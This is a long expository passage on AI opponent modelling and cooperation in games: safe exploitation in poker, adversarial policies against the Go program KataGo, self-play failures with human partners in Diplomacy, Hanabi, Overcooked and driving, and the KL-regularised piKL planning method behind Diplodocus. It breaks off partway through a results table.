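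Ganzfried and Sandholm at first conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, the average result that equilibrium play guarantees. They disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), which aims to win as much as possible from a flawed opponent while still securing at least the value of the game in expectation. As Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, the player keeps a running budget that grows whenever the opponent makes a mistake that lowers the opponent's expected result even against equilibrium play, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift. The player may switch to a best response only when that response's exploitability is no larger than the budget.

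Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, "forfeit", which loses 1 point to any of the usual three. A player who mixes rock, paper and scissors equally gains 1 point when the opponent forfeits. The player can then risk that point on one round of "always paper", which has an exploitability of 1. If the opponent answers with scissors, the player is back at 0, which is what the equal mix guaranteed. In larger games, the amount a player can risk is what the opponent's choices gave away on average, excluding winnings from lucky cards.

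In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the budget never grows, because every move ties on average with the equal mix. The poker bet has the same problem, since a caller who folds every time never gives a gift. Errors that equilibrium play leaves unpunished add nothing to the budget, so a player can exploit them safely only after the opponent has made other mistakes that do.

The original algorithms are harder to use in practice because they need an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for no-limit hold'em. Bard and colleagues noted that Ganzfried and Sandholm had combined opponent modelling with safe exploitation only in Kuhn poker, a toy version of the game, and that the calculations might be too slow for larger games. Jeary and Turrini relax the requirement by measuring safety against the worst result of whatever strategy the player started with. This keeps a guarantee, though a weaker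 one if the starting strategy was poor. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, similarly argue that the traditional standard is too strict, because in large games even programs that don't try to exploit anyone are exploitable.

### Choosing among prepared answers

Bard and colleagues developed implicit modelling, which uses a small set of counter-strategies prepared in advance. During play, the program estimates only how much each would win from the current opponent, without building a detailed model of that opponent. With four prepared strategies, it has four numbers to learn, however complicated the game is. The goal is to earn nearly as much as the best of the four would have earned.

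They started from records of 13 programs in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each, and computed data-biased responses to them. They then picked four that together did well against imitations of the whole field. During a match, the program plays a weighted mixture of the four and shifts weight towards whichever seems to be earning most. Each hand provides evidence about all four, because the program can calculate how likely each was to play the hand the same way. It also averages over the other private cards it might have held, which removes some of the luck.

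The researchers tested the program against the entrants in the 2011 competition, and it had no responses prepared for them. In matches of 3,000 hands, it won an average of 317 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The best other entrant won 277, and the group's own entry that year had won 224 and come third. The new program would therefore have won the event, which ranks programs by total winnings.

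That scoring system favours exploitation, because a program can win more from weak opponents than it loses to strong ones. One program in the 2011 field lost 783 per hand, more than it would have lost by folding every time. Professional poker players are unlikely to lose at a similar rate.

Another of their experiments compares the gain from modelling opponents as a group with the gain from adapting to each one. Against imitations of all the 2010 programs, a near-equilibrium strategy won 174 per hand. A single fixed response, computed from the pooled records of four of those programs, won 275, and the program that adapted during the match won 293. The fixed response therefore achieved about 85% of the adaptive program's improvement over the near-equilibrium strategy.

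In the terms used for human opponents, the pooled response relies on something like a population model, and the adaptive program adds in-encounter inference. The comparison involves computer programs, several with gross weaknesses, so the proportions may differ for people. But it fits the sample problem, because thousands of earlier encounters can reveal a common weakness before a match starts, while 3,000 hands leave limited time to find and exploit a weakness particular to one opponent.

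### Chess with a piece missing

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without a piece, such as a knight or the queen. Equilibrium play gives poor guidance here because a player who starts without a queen loses to perfect replies whatever they do. Every move therefore has the same value, and a theoretically perfect player has no reason to prefer a difficult trap to a simple exchange of pieces. To win, the player has to choose positions in which the opponent is likely to make a mistake, which requires some assumption about the opponent.

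Volunteers have adapted the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero for this purpose, and people can play the odds versions on the website Lichess. The engine has a setting called contempt, which represents how much stronger it is than its opponent. A higher value steers it towards positions in which the stronger side still has chances to win, and away from those heading for a draw. The odds versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games that the engine started a knight down.

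The contempt setting is a very simple population model. It represents a level of skill, but not how a particular grandmaster plays, which openings they dislike or when they run short of time. A model of the individual opponent might add to this advantage, but the odds versions win without one. Their results don't show how much the setting contributes, because the engine also calculates far better than any human, and a short time limit makes that difference larger.

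### Beating a superhuman program

People and programs can also exploit a superhuman player. KataGo, a Go program trained mainly by self-play, is far stronger than any human in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

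The attacking program beat KataGo mainly by luring it into forming a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo failed to recognise the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The attacking program was otherwise weak at Go, and amateurs could beat it. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs. A skilled human learned the method and used it to win without a computer's help.

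The attacker had a perfect model of its particular opponent and as many practice games as it needed, which a poker player rarely gets. A person facing KataGo in a single match would have had little hope of finding the trap. But once someone had found it, anyone could learn it, because KataGo's weakness did not change from one game to the next.

Self-play made KataGo superhuman but left it highly exploitable, so beating human champions doesn't show that a program is hard to exploit. Pluribus's matches with professionals don't show that it is hard to exploit either, because none of its opponents had trained for millions of hands to defeat it.

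Defending KataGo has been difficult. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that the underlying weakness survived training against their attack. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of the same ring trap.

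## Why does self-play fail with human partners, and can it be repaired without human data?

Finding KataGo's weakness took a trained attacker, but self-play has another weakness that appears without one, when a program has to cooperate with people it did not train with. For example, researchers used one learning algorithm on both a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy and the full seven-player game. The algorithm beat top human players at the two-player version but did poorly in the full game among programs that play like people.

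### The rules of Diplomacy

Each of the seven players commands a European power at the start of the twentieth century. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Players begin with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each. At the end of each game year they add or remove units to match the number of centres they hold. A player who controls 18 centres wins.

Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, or support another unit's move or defence, and a fleet can carry an army across water. An army cannot dislodge another by itself, but with one supporter it outnumbers a lone defender two to one and dislodges it, unless someone attacks the supporting unit and so cancels the support.

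In Diplomacy, a unit may support any player's units, including a rival's. Only one player can win, but players rarely get far alone, so they form temporary alliances and later break them. Most AI research on the game has used the "no-press" version, in which players cannot send messages and have to signal through their orders. A player can suggest an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, *No Press Diplomacy*, 2019).

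Many games end in a draw. Researchers then usually score player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centres, as

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

If four survivors hold 10, 10, 8 and 6 centres, each player with 10 scores 100/300, or 33%. An outright winner scores 100%. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so equally good players average 14.3% each.

### How DORA learns

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presented DORA, a program that starts from random play and learns without human games. It trains a neural network called a value network to estimate how well each player will do from a given position. A second, the proposal network, suggests sets of orders worth considering, because a player often has more than $10^{20}$ to choose from.

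On each turn of a practice game, DORA draws 250 sets of orders per player from the proposal network and keeps the 50 likeliest. It then treats the turn as a small game of its own, in which the payoff is the value network's estimate of the position that follows. It approximates an equilibrium of this small game with the same rule that Pluribus used to turn regrets into probabilities, and it usually plays accordingly. Afterwards it adjusts its estimate of the position it started from:

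$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\, V(f(s,a))\Big).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimated value of position $s$, $r(s)$ is any reward received there, and $\sigma(a)$ is the probability that the players' combined orders are $a$. $f(s,a)$ is the resulting position, $\alpha$ sets how fast the estimate changes, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Meanwhile, the proposal network learns to suggest orders that have high probability in the equilibrium.

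This process could miss a good set of orders if the proposal network never generated it. In one game, an early version of the program, playing France, left an army deep in Austrian territory and rated it safe. Only two of Austria's millions of possible sets of orders would dislodge the army, and human players quickly found them. A random draw would find one about once in a million tries. DORA therefore also takes sets of orders it already rates highly, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and keeps any change that does clearly better. The final version learned the orders that dislodge the army.

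Bakhtin and colleagues prove that a simplified form of this procedure converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but they have no such proof for games with seven players.

### Two players and seven

In the two-player version, France plays Austria on the full map under the same rules. The researchers invited five leading players, including the top-ranked one on webDiplomacy, and let them practise against DORA as often as they liked. DORA won 87% of the 26 games that counted. Its average score was 78% after correcting for luck in its own random choices.

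Like KataGo, DORA was still vulnerable to an opponent trained to beat it. The researchers froze DORA and continued training a copy of its networks to find the best responses to it. The copy won 90.5% of its games against DORA, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for better orders during play.

For the seven-player game, the researchers needed opponents that played like people, and used a program called SearchBot. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built it by behavioural cloning, which means training a program to imitate recorded human choices. They used 46,148 games from webDiplomacy and trained only on the choices of players with above-average ratings. On each turn SearchBot lists the orders that its imitation network considers likely for every player and approximates an equilibrium among them. It assumes that on later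 turns everyone, itself included, will play like the imitation network. In 116 anonymous games against people, its average score was 26.6%, almost twice an equal share, and it ranked 17th of 901 players on the site.

The table gives the average score of one program in games where copies of another program controlled the other six powers.

| Single program | Six opponents | Score of the single program |
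|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |

These scores don't fit a single ranking by strength. DORA falls below an equal share among SearchBots, but SearchBot does far worse among DORAs. DORA also does badly among copies of a program that differs from it only in the random numbers used in training. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each training run probably settled into its own equilibrium, in which outsiders do badly. In a later tournament with people, DORA averaged 13% over 50 games, about an equal share and similar to its result among SearchBots.

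The human-started program used almost the same algorithm as DORA but began with networks trained on human games. During self-play it considered only orders suggested by a frozen network that imitated people. Better network design does not explain its 36.3% score, because a SearchBot rebuilt with the same design scored only 13.9% against six copies of the original SearchBot.

Self-play reduced this advantage as training continued. The human-started program scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000. A version that could change its own suggestions during self-play had fallen to 20.5% after 100,000. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues measured the same drift by testing how well programs predicted the moves people made in recorded games. Programs with nothing tying them to human play got worse at this as training continued.

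### Matching an ally's order

A single attack illustrates how these incompatible equilibria arise. Suppose an Italian army holds Burgundy. France has an army next to it in Paris, Germany has one in Munich, and both want the Italians out. One army must move into Burgundy while the other supports it, and the support order must name the exact move the ally makes.

| | Germany attacks | Germany supports a French attack |
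|---|---|---|
| **France attacks** | Both attacks fail | The attack succeeds |
| **France supports a German attack** | The attack succeeds | Nobody moves |

Both successful combinations are equilibria, and the rules favour neither. If copies of one program settle on the western power attacking, the attack will succeed every time they play each other. A second group of copies may settle on the eastern power attacking, which works equally well within that group. But if a France from the first group allies with a Germany from the second, both will attack at once and both attacks will fail. Two players who chose their roles by tossing coins would succeed half the time, so a program with the wrong convention can do worse than one with no convention.

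A full game contains many choices like this, such as which province to attack and whom to ally with. The program cannot learn which choices people make from more self-play, because every partner it trains with plays the way it does.

Self-play can damage cooperation in ways other than producing incompatible conventions. Before DORA, Paquette and colleagues trained a program called DipNet to imitate people, using more than 150,000 human games, and then trained a version of it further by self-play. They counted support for another power as effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. In games between copies of the imitation program, 10.2% of this support was effective. After self-play, 5.3% was effective, although the program offered such support slightly more often.

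In those games all seven players were copies of one program, so a clash of conventions cannot explain the decline. The researchers compare it with earlier results from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Simple reward-driven learners often fail to learn to cooperate in that game too. The two versions of DipNet had similar skill ratings, so the ratings alone would not have shown that one cooperated less effectively.

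### When people refuse a profitable offer

A program can also fail with people because they don't act as the theory predicts from their payoffs. The standard example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 10 coins and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

A responder who cares only about money should accept a single coin, since one is better than none. A proposer who expects this should offer 1 and keep 9. In another Nash equilibrium, the responder plans to refuse anything below 5 and the proposer offers 5, but this responder would have no reason to carry out the threat after receiving a lower offer. Two copies of a reward-maximising program that learned together would therefore tend towards very small offers.

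Now suppose that people accept an offer of 1 only 20% of the time and an offer of 5 95% of the time. These rates are invented to show the arithmetic. The proposer's average earnings are

$$\text{offer 1: } 0.20 \times 9 = 1.8, \qquad \text{offer 5: } 0.95 \times 5 = 4.75.$$

The program that follows the theory earns less than half of what it could. In laboratory experiments, proposers commonly offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders often reject offers below about 20%, so the example is realistic in direction but not in its numbers.

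In the ultimatum game, some responders refuse a low offer, which costs both players money, because they prefer that to an unfair split. They are acting on this preference rather than following a different convention about how to coordinate. The proposer needs a simple population model of how often people refuse offers of each size. The rules of the game do not contain this information, and self-play cannot supply it unless someone builds a preference for fairness into the program. Paquette and colleagues note similar behaviour in Diplomacy, where players sometimes make poor moves to avenge a perceived slight.

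### Avoiding arbitrary choices

Some researchers have tried to make self-play programs better partners without using human data. One approach is to train a program to avoid choices that depend on an arbitrary convention.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one without talking, and they score only if they pick the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play program learns to pull one of the 1-point levers and scores 1 with a copy of itself. A program from another training run may well have settled on a different lever. If each has picked one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do much better if both pulled the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

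Other-play finds this answer by shuffling the labels during training. The program practises with a copy of itself whose view of the game has been relabelled in a way that leaves the rules unchanged. It looks for the strategy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)\right],$$

where $J$ is the shared score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two partners' strategies, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling. A program that always pulls its favourite 1-point lever now meets a partner who could be pulling any of the nine. The 0.9 lever stays the same under every relabelling, so it pays 0.9 each time.

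Other-play requires knowing in advance which labels are interchangeable, and it helps only if some option stands out. If two drivers had to choose a side of the road and both sides were alike, other-play could do no better than choosing at random. Each country has already chosen a side, but a program would have to learn which one from an outside source.

### Playing Hanabi with people

Hanabi is a cooperative card game that depends heavily on conventions. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, each pointing out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Experienced partners give hints extra meaning, such as "play this card now".

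Programs trained by self-play develop their own conventions. In early tests reported in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), different learning programs scored barely above zero when paired with each other. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a leading self-play method scored about 24 with its training partner and 2.5 with programs from separate training runs. One program used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

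Other-play treats the colours as interchangeable, so codes tied to a particular colour no longer help. It raised the average score with separately trained partners from 2.5 to 15.3. Also training the program to predict whether its own cards were playable raised the score to 22.1.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot, and did better with the other-play bot on 15 of the 20 decks. With the self-play bot, 85% of games ended because the team made too many mistakes, compared with 45% with the other-play bot. The sample is small, but the gap in scores is large compared with the standard errors of about 1.2 points.

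The self-play bot scored about 21 with copies from other training runs but 9.15 with people, which shows that a program can play well with similar programs and still be a bad partner for humans.

The other-play result also left room for improvement. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average score of 17 for pairs of people on an online Hanabi site, and 15 for the best program built from hand-written rules. The players and conditions differed, so these comparisons are rough.

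Score is also an incomplete measure of a good partner. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with a rule-based program and a learned one. The teams scored about the same, but the people preferred the rule-based partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) likewise found that a team's final score only weakly predicted how much the human liked the AI. People may be less willing to keep working with a partner whose choices look irrational to them, even if those choices work.

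Off-belief learning, a 2021 method, goes further than other-play in removing private codes. During training, the program interprets a partner's earlier actions as if they came from a fixed, simple strategy, such as random play. If the partner hints that two cards are blue, the program then learns only that they are blue. The first tests used computer partners, including one trained to imitate people, rather than live players. A program that reads hints literally will be easy to understand, but it may miss what a human partner meant to imply.

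Human data produced a strong result in the same game. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired people of varying skill with unfamiliar partners, who were either human experts with more than 500 hours of experience or programs trained with human games. Two of the programs outscored the experts. The comparison favours the programs somewhat, because experts usually play with people they know and refine their conventions between games. Still, it shows that a model of people in general can be enough to cooperate well with a stranger.

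### A kitchen full of practice partners

The best evidence that a program can do without human data comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many dishes as possible. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues found that self-play programs played this game excellently with copies of themselves but much worse with people. A program trained with a model of human players, built from recorded games, did better with people.

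Strouse and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2021. They trained a group of self-play programs from different random starting points, saved versions from early, middle and late in training, and then trained a new program to cooperate with all of them. These practice partners had not learned from people, but they varied in skill and habits, so the new program could not rely on one private convention. Human participants scored higher with this program than with a self-play program or one trained on a model of human play, and they preferred it as a partner.

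Human data is therefore not always necessary for working well with people. In a shared kitchen, each cook can see where the other is going, and there are a limited number of sensible ways to divide the work, so practice with varied programs can cover much of what people do. Such practice helps only if it includes something close to human behaviour, so it may not work as well in games where players communicate through more complex conventions. Hu and colleagues also tried training a population of agents in Hanabi, but their version did not learn to coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

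In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues judged that methods without human data had succeeded in simplified settings but had not yet matched people in large cooperative games. Later work has often reintroduced some human knowledge. *The Convention Gap* describes a 2025 Hanabi project that builds artificial human partners from online games and another project that gives programs human-style conventions as ready-made actions.

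### Thirty minutes of human driving

Researchers have tested the same idea in driving, where a failure to coordinate can injure someone. Drivers have different destinations but all want to avoid a crash, and they rely on conventions about lanes, gaps and who goes first. GIGAFLOW (2025) learned to drive through large-scale self-play, without recorded human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) accepts GIGAFLOW as evidence that self-play can produce robust driving, but warns that programs trained only to maximise reward may behave in ways people cannot anticipate.

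GIGAFLOW also relied on human knowledge. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), it needed nine separately tuned reward terms and random variation in its training conditions to drive cautiously and naturally. When designers tune rewards until a program drives the way people expect, they give it knowledge that it would otherwise get from recordings of people driving.

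Cornelisse and colleagues tried a simpler reward, which gave 1 point for reaching a destination and subtracted 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They trained one program by self-play with this reward alone. They trained others also by self-play, but added a penalty for departing from a model that had learned to imitate a small amount of recorded human driving. Each program trained for the equivalent of about 63 years of driving.

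The programs were tested on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes not used in training. In each scene, a program drove one car while the other vehicles followed the paths people had taken.

| Training method | Human driving data | Collisions the program caused | Left the road | Reached the destination safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
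| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation, with further tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

The program caused two-thirds fewer collisions when half an hour of human driving data was added to its training, but its overall success rate did not rise because it left the road more often. Ten minutes of data made overall performance worse, and 30 hours was little better than 30 minutes. Imitation alone needed far more data and still performed worse, so most of the program's driving skill came from self-play, and the human data mainly changed its style.

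That change in style made collisions less severe. The program trained by self-play alone drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, finishing its drives in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for the programs with the penalty. About 23% of the collisions it caused involved a speed change of more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. For the programs with the penalty, the share was 2%.

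The recorded cars in these tests could not respond to the program, whereas human drivers might have braked or swerved to avoid some of the collisions, or reacted in other ways. On the 200 hardest scenes, the programs with the imitation penalty caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. Even the program described as using no human driving data was trained on real road maps, with starting positions and destinations taken from recorded traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues did not test GIGAFLOW, so their results show that a little human data can replace a lot of reward tuning, but not which approach produces the better driver.

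## How does piKL plan around a model of people?

The driving experiment penalised a program during training for departing from an imitation model built from human data. piKL applies a similar penalty while a program plans its next move. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* to address weaknesses in the two established ways of building a program for a game like Diplomacy. Behavioural cloning predicts human moves well, but the programs often play worse than the people they imitate. Self-play can produce much stronger programs, but people find their moves hard to understand and coordinate with. A program that uses piKL looks for moves with high rewards, minus a penalty for moves that people rarely make.

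### Reward minus a penalty

The anchor policy supplies the standard of human behaviour. It is a network that has learned by behavioural cloning how often people choose each action in a given situation. Write $\tau_i$ for player $i$'s anchor policy, $\pi_i$ for the strategy the player follows and $\pi_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone else. piKL gives the player an adjusted payoff:

$$\tilde{u}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

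The first term, $u_i$, is the ordinary expected reward, which in Diplomacy comes from a value network. The second is the penalty, and $\lambda_i$ sets its weight. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 10% of the time and the second 90%. A program has a divergence of 0 if it copies these frequencies, 0.51 if it chooses each action half the time, and $\log 10$, or 2.30, if it always chooses the first. Always choosing the second gives only 0.11, because people usually choose it too.

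The best strategy under this payoff has a simple form. Let $Q(a)$ be the average reward of action $a$. At the best strategy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total, so $Q(a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$ must be the same for every action. Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

The program multiplies the human frequency of each action by a factor that grows with the action's reward. If people play the first action 10% of the time and the second 90%, and the actions are worth 0.5 and 0.4 respectively, the program's odds of playing the first are $\frac{10}{90} \times \exp(0.1/\lambda)$.

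| λ | Factor in favour of the better action | How often piKL plays it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23.2% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

At λ = 0.1, playing the better action 23.2% of the time earns an adjusted payoff of 0.416, and copying people earns 0.410. Always playing the better action earns 0.270, because the penalty is larger than the extra reward.

The anchor matters most for actions that people almost never take. For example, a person might give one set of orders only once in a million times and nearly always choose a particular alternative. At λ = 0.1, piKL would give the rare orders only about 2% of the time, even if they turned a certain loss (a score of 0) into a certain win (a score of 1). At λ = 0.0001, it would give them almost every time if they raised the score by just 0.002.

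### An equilibrium of a changed game

The reward of an action in Diplomacy depends on what the other six players do, so the program has to work out everyone's strategy together. It does this with a variant of hedge, an equilibrium-finding algorithm that does the same job as the regret rule in Pluribus and DORA. The program simulates all the players for several hundred iterations. On each iteration every simulated player draws an action, and the program records what each alternative would have earned against the others' choices. If $Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average of these rewards so far, the player's strategy on iteration $t$ is

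$$\pi^t(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right).$$

The temperature $\kappa$ spreads the probabilities more evenly in early iterations, when the averages are based on few samples, and shrinks towards zero as the averages become reliable. In the two-action example with λ = 0.1, the program would play the better action 35% of the time when $\kappa$ was also 0.1. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the rule approaches the formula above and the share falls towards 23.2%. If λ is 0, the anchor has no effect and the rule is ordinary hedge.

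piKL includes a penalty for acting unlike people in every simulated player's payoff, so it looks for an equilibrium of a changed game in which players weigh winning against that penalty. The table gives this equilibrium for rock-paper-scissors when both players have the rock-lover's mix as their anchor, along with each strategy's exploitability under the ordinary rules.

| λ | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
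|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 46% | 32% | 22% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 34% | 35% | 31% | 0.03 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |

At λ = 1 both players still favour rock, but each plays more paper than in the anchor because the other favours rock. Neither the anchor nor the ordinary equilibrium includes this adjustment. The resulting strategies describe players who have habits and also respond to other people's habits.

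piKL therefore combines equilibrium play with a human model by including the model in the equilibrium calculation, and λ determines how much the model counts. In two-player zero-sum games, Jacob and colleagues prove that the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium of the changed game. They also prove that exploitability in the original game is at most $\lambda\beta$, where $\beta$ is the logarithm of one over the anchor's smallest probability. For the rock-lover's mix, $\beta$ is $\log 4$, or 1.39, so the bound at λ = 0.1 is 0.14, well above the actual exploitability of 0.03.

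With seven players, this protection disappears, and ordinary hedge approaches only a looser kind of equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Bakhtin and colleagues note, however, that in practice hedge often comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

Since the 1990s, economists have used a related idea called quantal response equilibrium, in which people sometimes choose worse actions, but less often than better ones, and everyone takes the others' errors into account. Jacob and colleagues point out that piKL leads to this kind of equilibrium if the anchor gives every action the same probability. piKL also uses evidence about which actions people tend to choose, beyond how much each one earns.

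### Does planning improve the prediction of people?

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues found that adding a search for good moves to an imitation model made it more accurate at predicting people's moves. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which follows one possible line of play at a time and favours moves that have done well so far or to which an imitation network gives a high probability. Earlier work had shown that this kind of search approximately maximises reward minus a KL penalty, so the weight on the imitation network acts much like λ.

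The chess experiments started from Maia, a set of networks that each imitate players of one skill level and learned from about 10 million online games. The network for players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted the move a player actually made 53.2% of the time. Adding a search of 50 simulated lines raised its accuracy to 54.3%. In Go, search improved the accuracy of a network trained on about 73,000 professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small but much larger than the standard error of about 0.1 points. At the same settings, the programs with search won about 88% of their games against the networks alone.

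Too little weight on the imitation network made predictions of human moves worse. At the lowest weight tested, accuracy in chess fell to 52.4%, below that of the imitation network without search. KataGo, which learned to play Go without an imitation network, matched professional moves at most 43% of the time.

Search helped most with strong players who had time to think. For players rated 1900 to 1999, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in the slowest games. For those rated 1100 to 1199, the gain was only about 0.2 points overall. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more, so a model of them should include planning. This would also explain why the strongest Maia network plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates.

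These chess and Go results come from tree search, not from the hedge version of piKL that handles simultaneous moves. In Diplomacy, the hedge version played better than the imitation anchor but did not clearly predict people's orders better. At λ = 0.1, it was about as accurate as the anchor and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of it. At λ = 0.001, a small pull towards human play, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

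### Assuming different kinds of people

A player with a high λ follows human habits closely, while one with a low λ mostly maximises reward. Using a single λ implies that everyone responds to rewards to the same degree, so Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a range of values in DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda"). On each iteration, every simulated player draws a λ at random from the range, which represents uncertainty about the type of person the program is facing.

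A range of λ values gives large mistakes more probability than a single λ does. Suppose players are split equally among λ values of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. In the two-action example, they would choose the better action 81% of the time on average, and a single λ of about 0.028 gives the same figure. If the better action is worth 0.7 instead of 0.5, the usual human choice becomes a serious blunder. The single-λ model then predicts the blunder about once in 6,000 times, while the mixed model still predicts it about 8% of the time. A program that relies on the single-λ model could plan badly against a player who sticks to a habit even when it is a serious mistake.

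DiL-piKL also separates the λ a program assumes for players in general from the λ it uses to choose its own move. The other players don't know that the program gives reward unusual weight, so it computes the equilibrium as if it were an ordinary member of the population and then plays with a low λ. Extreme settings of the two values give three familiar methods.

| λ assumed for the other players | λ for the program's own move | Result |
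|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Imitation of people |
| Very high | 0 | Best response to imitated people |
| 0 | 0 | Equilibrium of the original game |
| A range, from low to high | Low | Near-best response to people who partly respond to rewards |

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the first setting gives the rock-lover's mix, the second gives paper every time, and the third gives the equal mix. Bakhtin and colleagues used the setting in the last row against people. Their program usually assumed the four values in the example above and played at 0.0001. On the first turn, it assumed higher values and played at 0.01, which made its openings more varied and closer to human ones.

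### Training Diplodocus

When Bakhtin and colleagues added DiL-piKL planning to networks that had learned only from human games, it scored little better than ordinary hedge. The value network estimated how a position would turn out if players continued as they did in the recorded games, and these estimates limited what the planning could achieve.

RL-DiL-piKL therefore uses DiL-piKL in self-play, in place of DORA's equilibrium calculation. The networks are first trained on the human data, and the anchor policy stays fixed throughout self-play training. The simulated players in each practice game include types who stay close to human habits and types who mostly pursue reward. The value network learns from the resulting positions, and the proposal network learns to suggest both ordinary human orders and stronger ones.

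The fixed anchor distinguishes this method from self-play that only starts with human data. The programs that started that way drifted away from human play as training went on. Diplodocus, which was trained with RL-DiL-piKL, improved its score and still predicted human moves well.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low was trained with players whose λ was 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with players whose λ was 0.01 or 0.1. The researchers also trained BRBot, an approximate best response to the anchor policy, which imitates people. In its training, one player maximised reward while the other six followed the anchor policy.

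### Two hundred games against people

The tournament used the version of Diplomacy without messages. Across 200 games, 62 people of varying skill played against four programs: the two versions of Diplodocus, BRBot and DORA. Each program played 50 games, always against six people. Players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one, and all accounts were anonymous. The organisers paid people by the hour, not by results, to discourage collusion.

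Bakhtin and colleagues ranked the 43 participants who played at least five games by Elo, a rating that here accounts for the strength of a player's opponents and the European powers the player drew. In a separate test, they had programs play with a mixed pool of other programs. An equal share in either setting is 14.3%, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Player | Average score among people | Elo rank | Average score among programs |
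|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 | 28% ± 1 |
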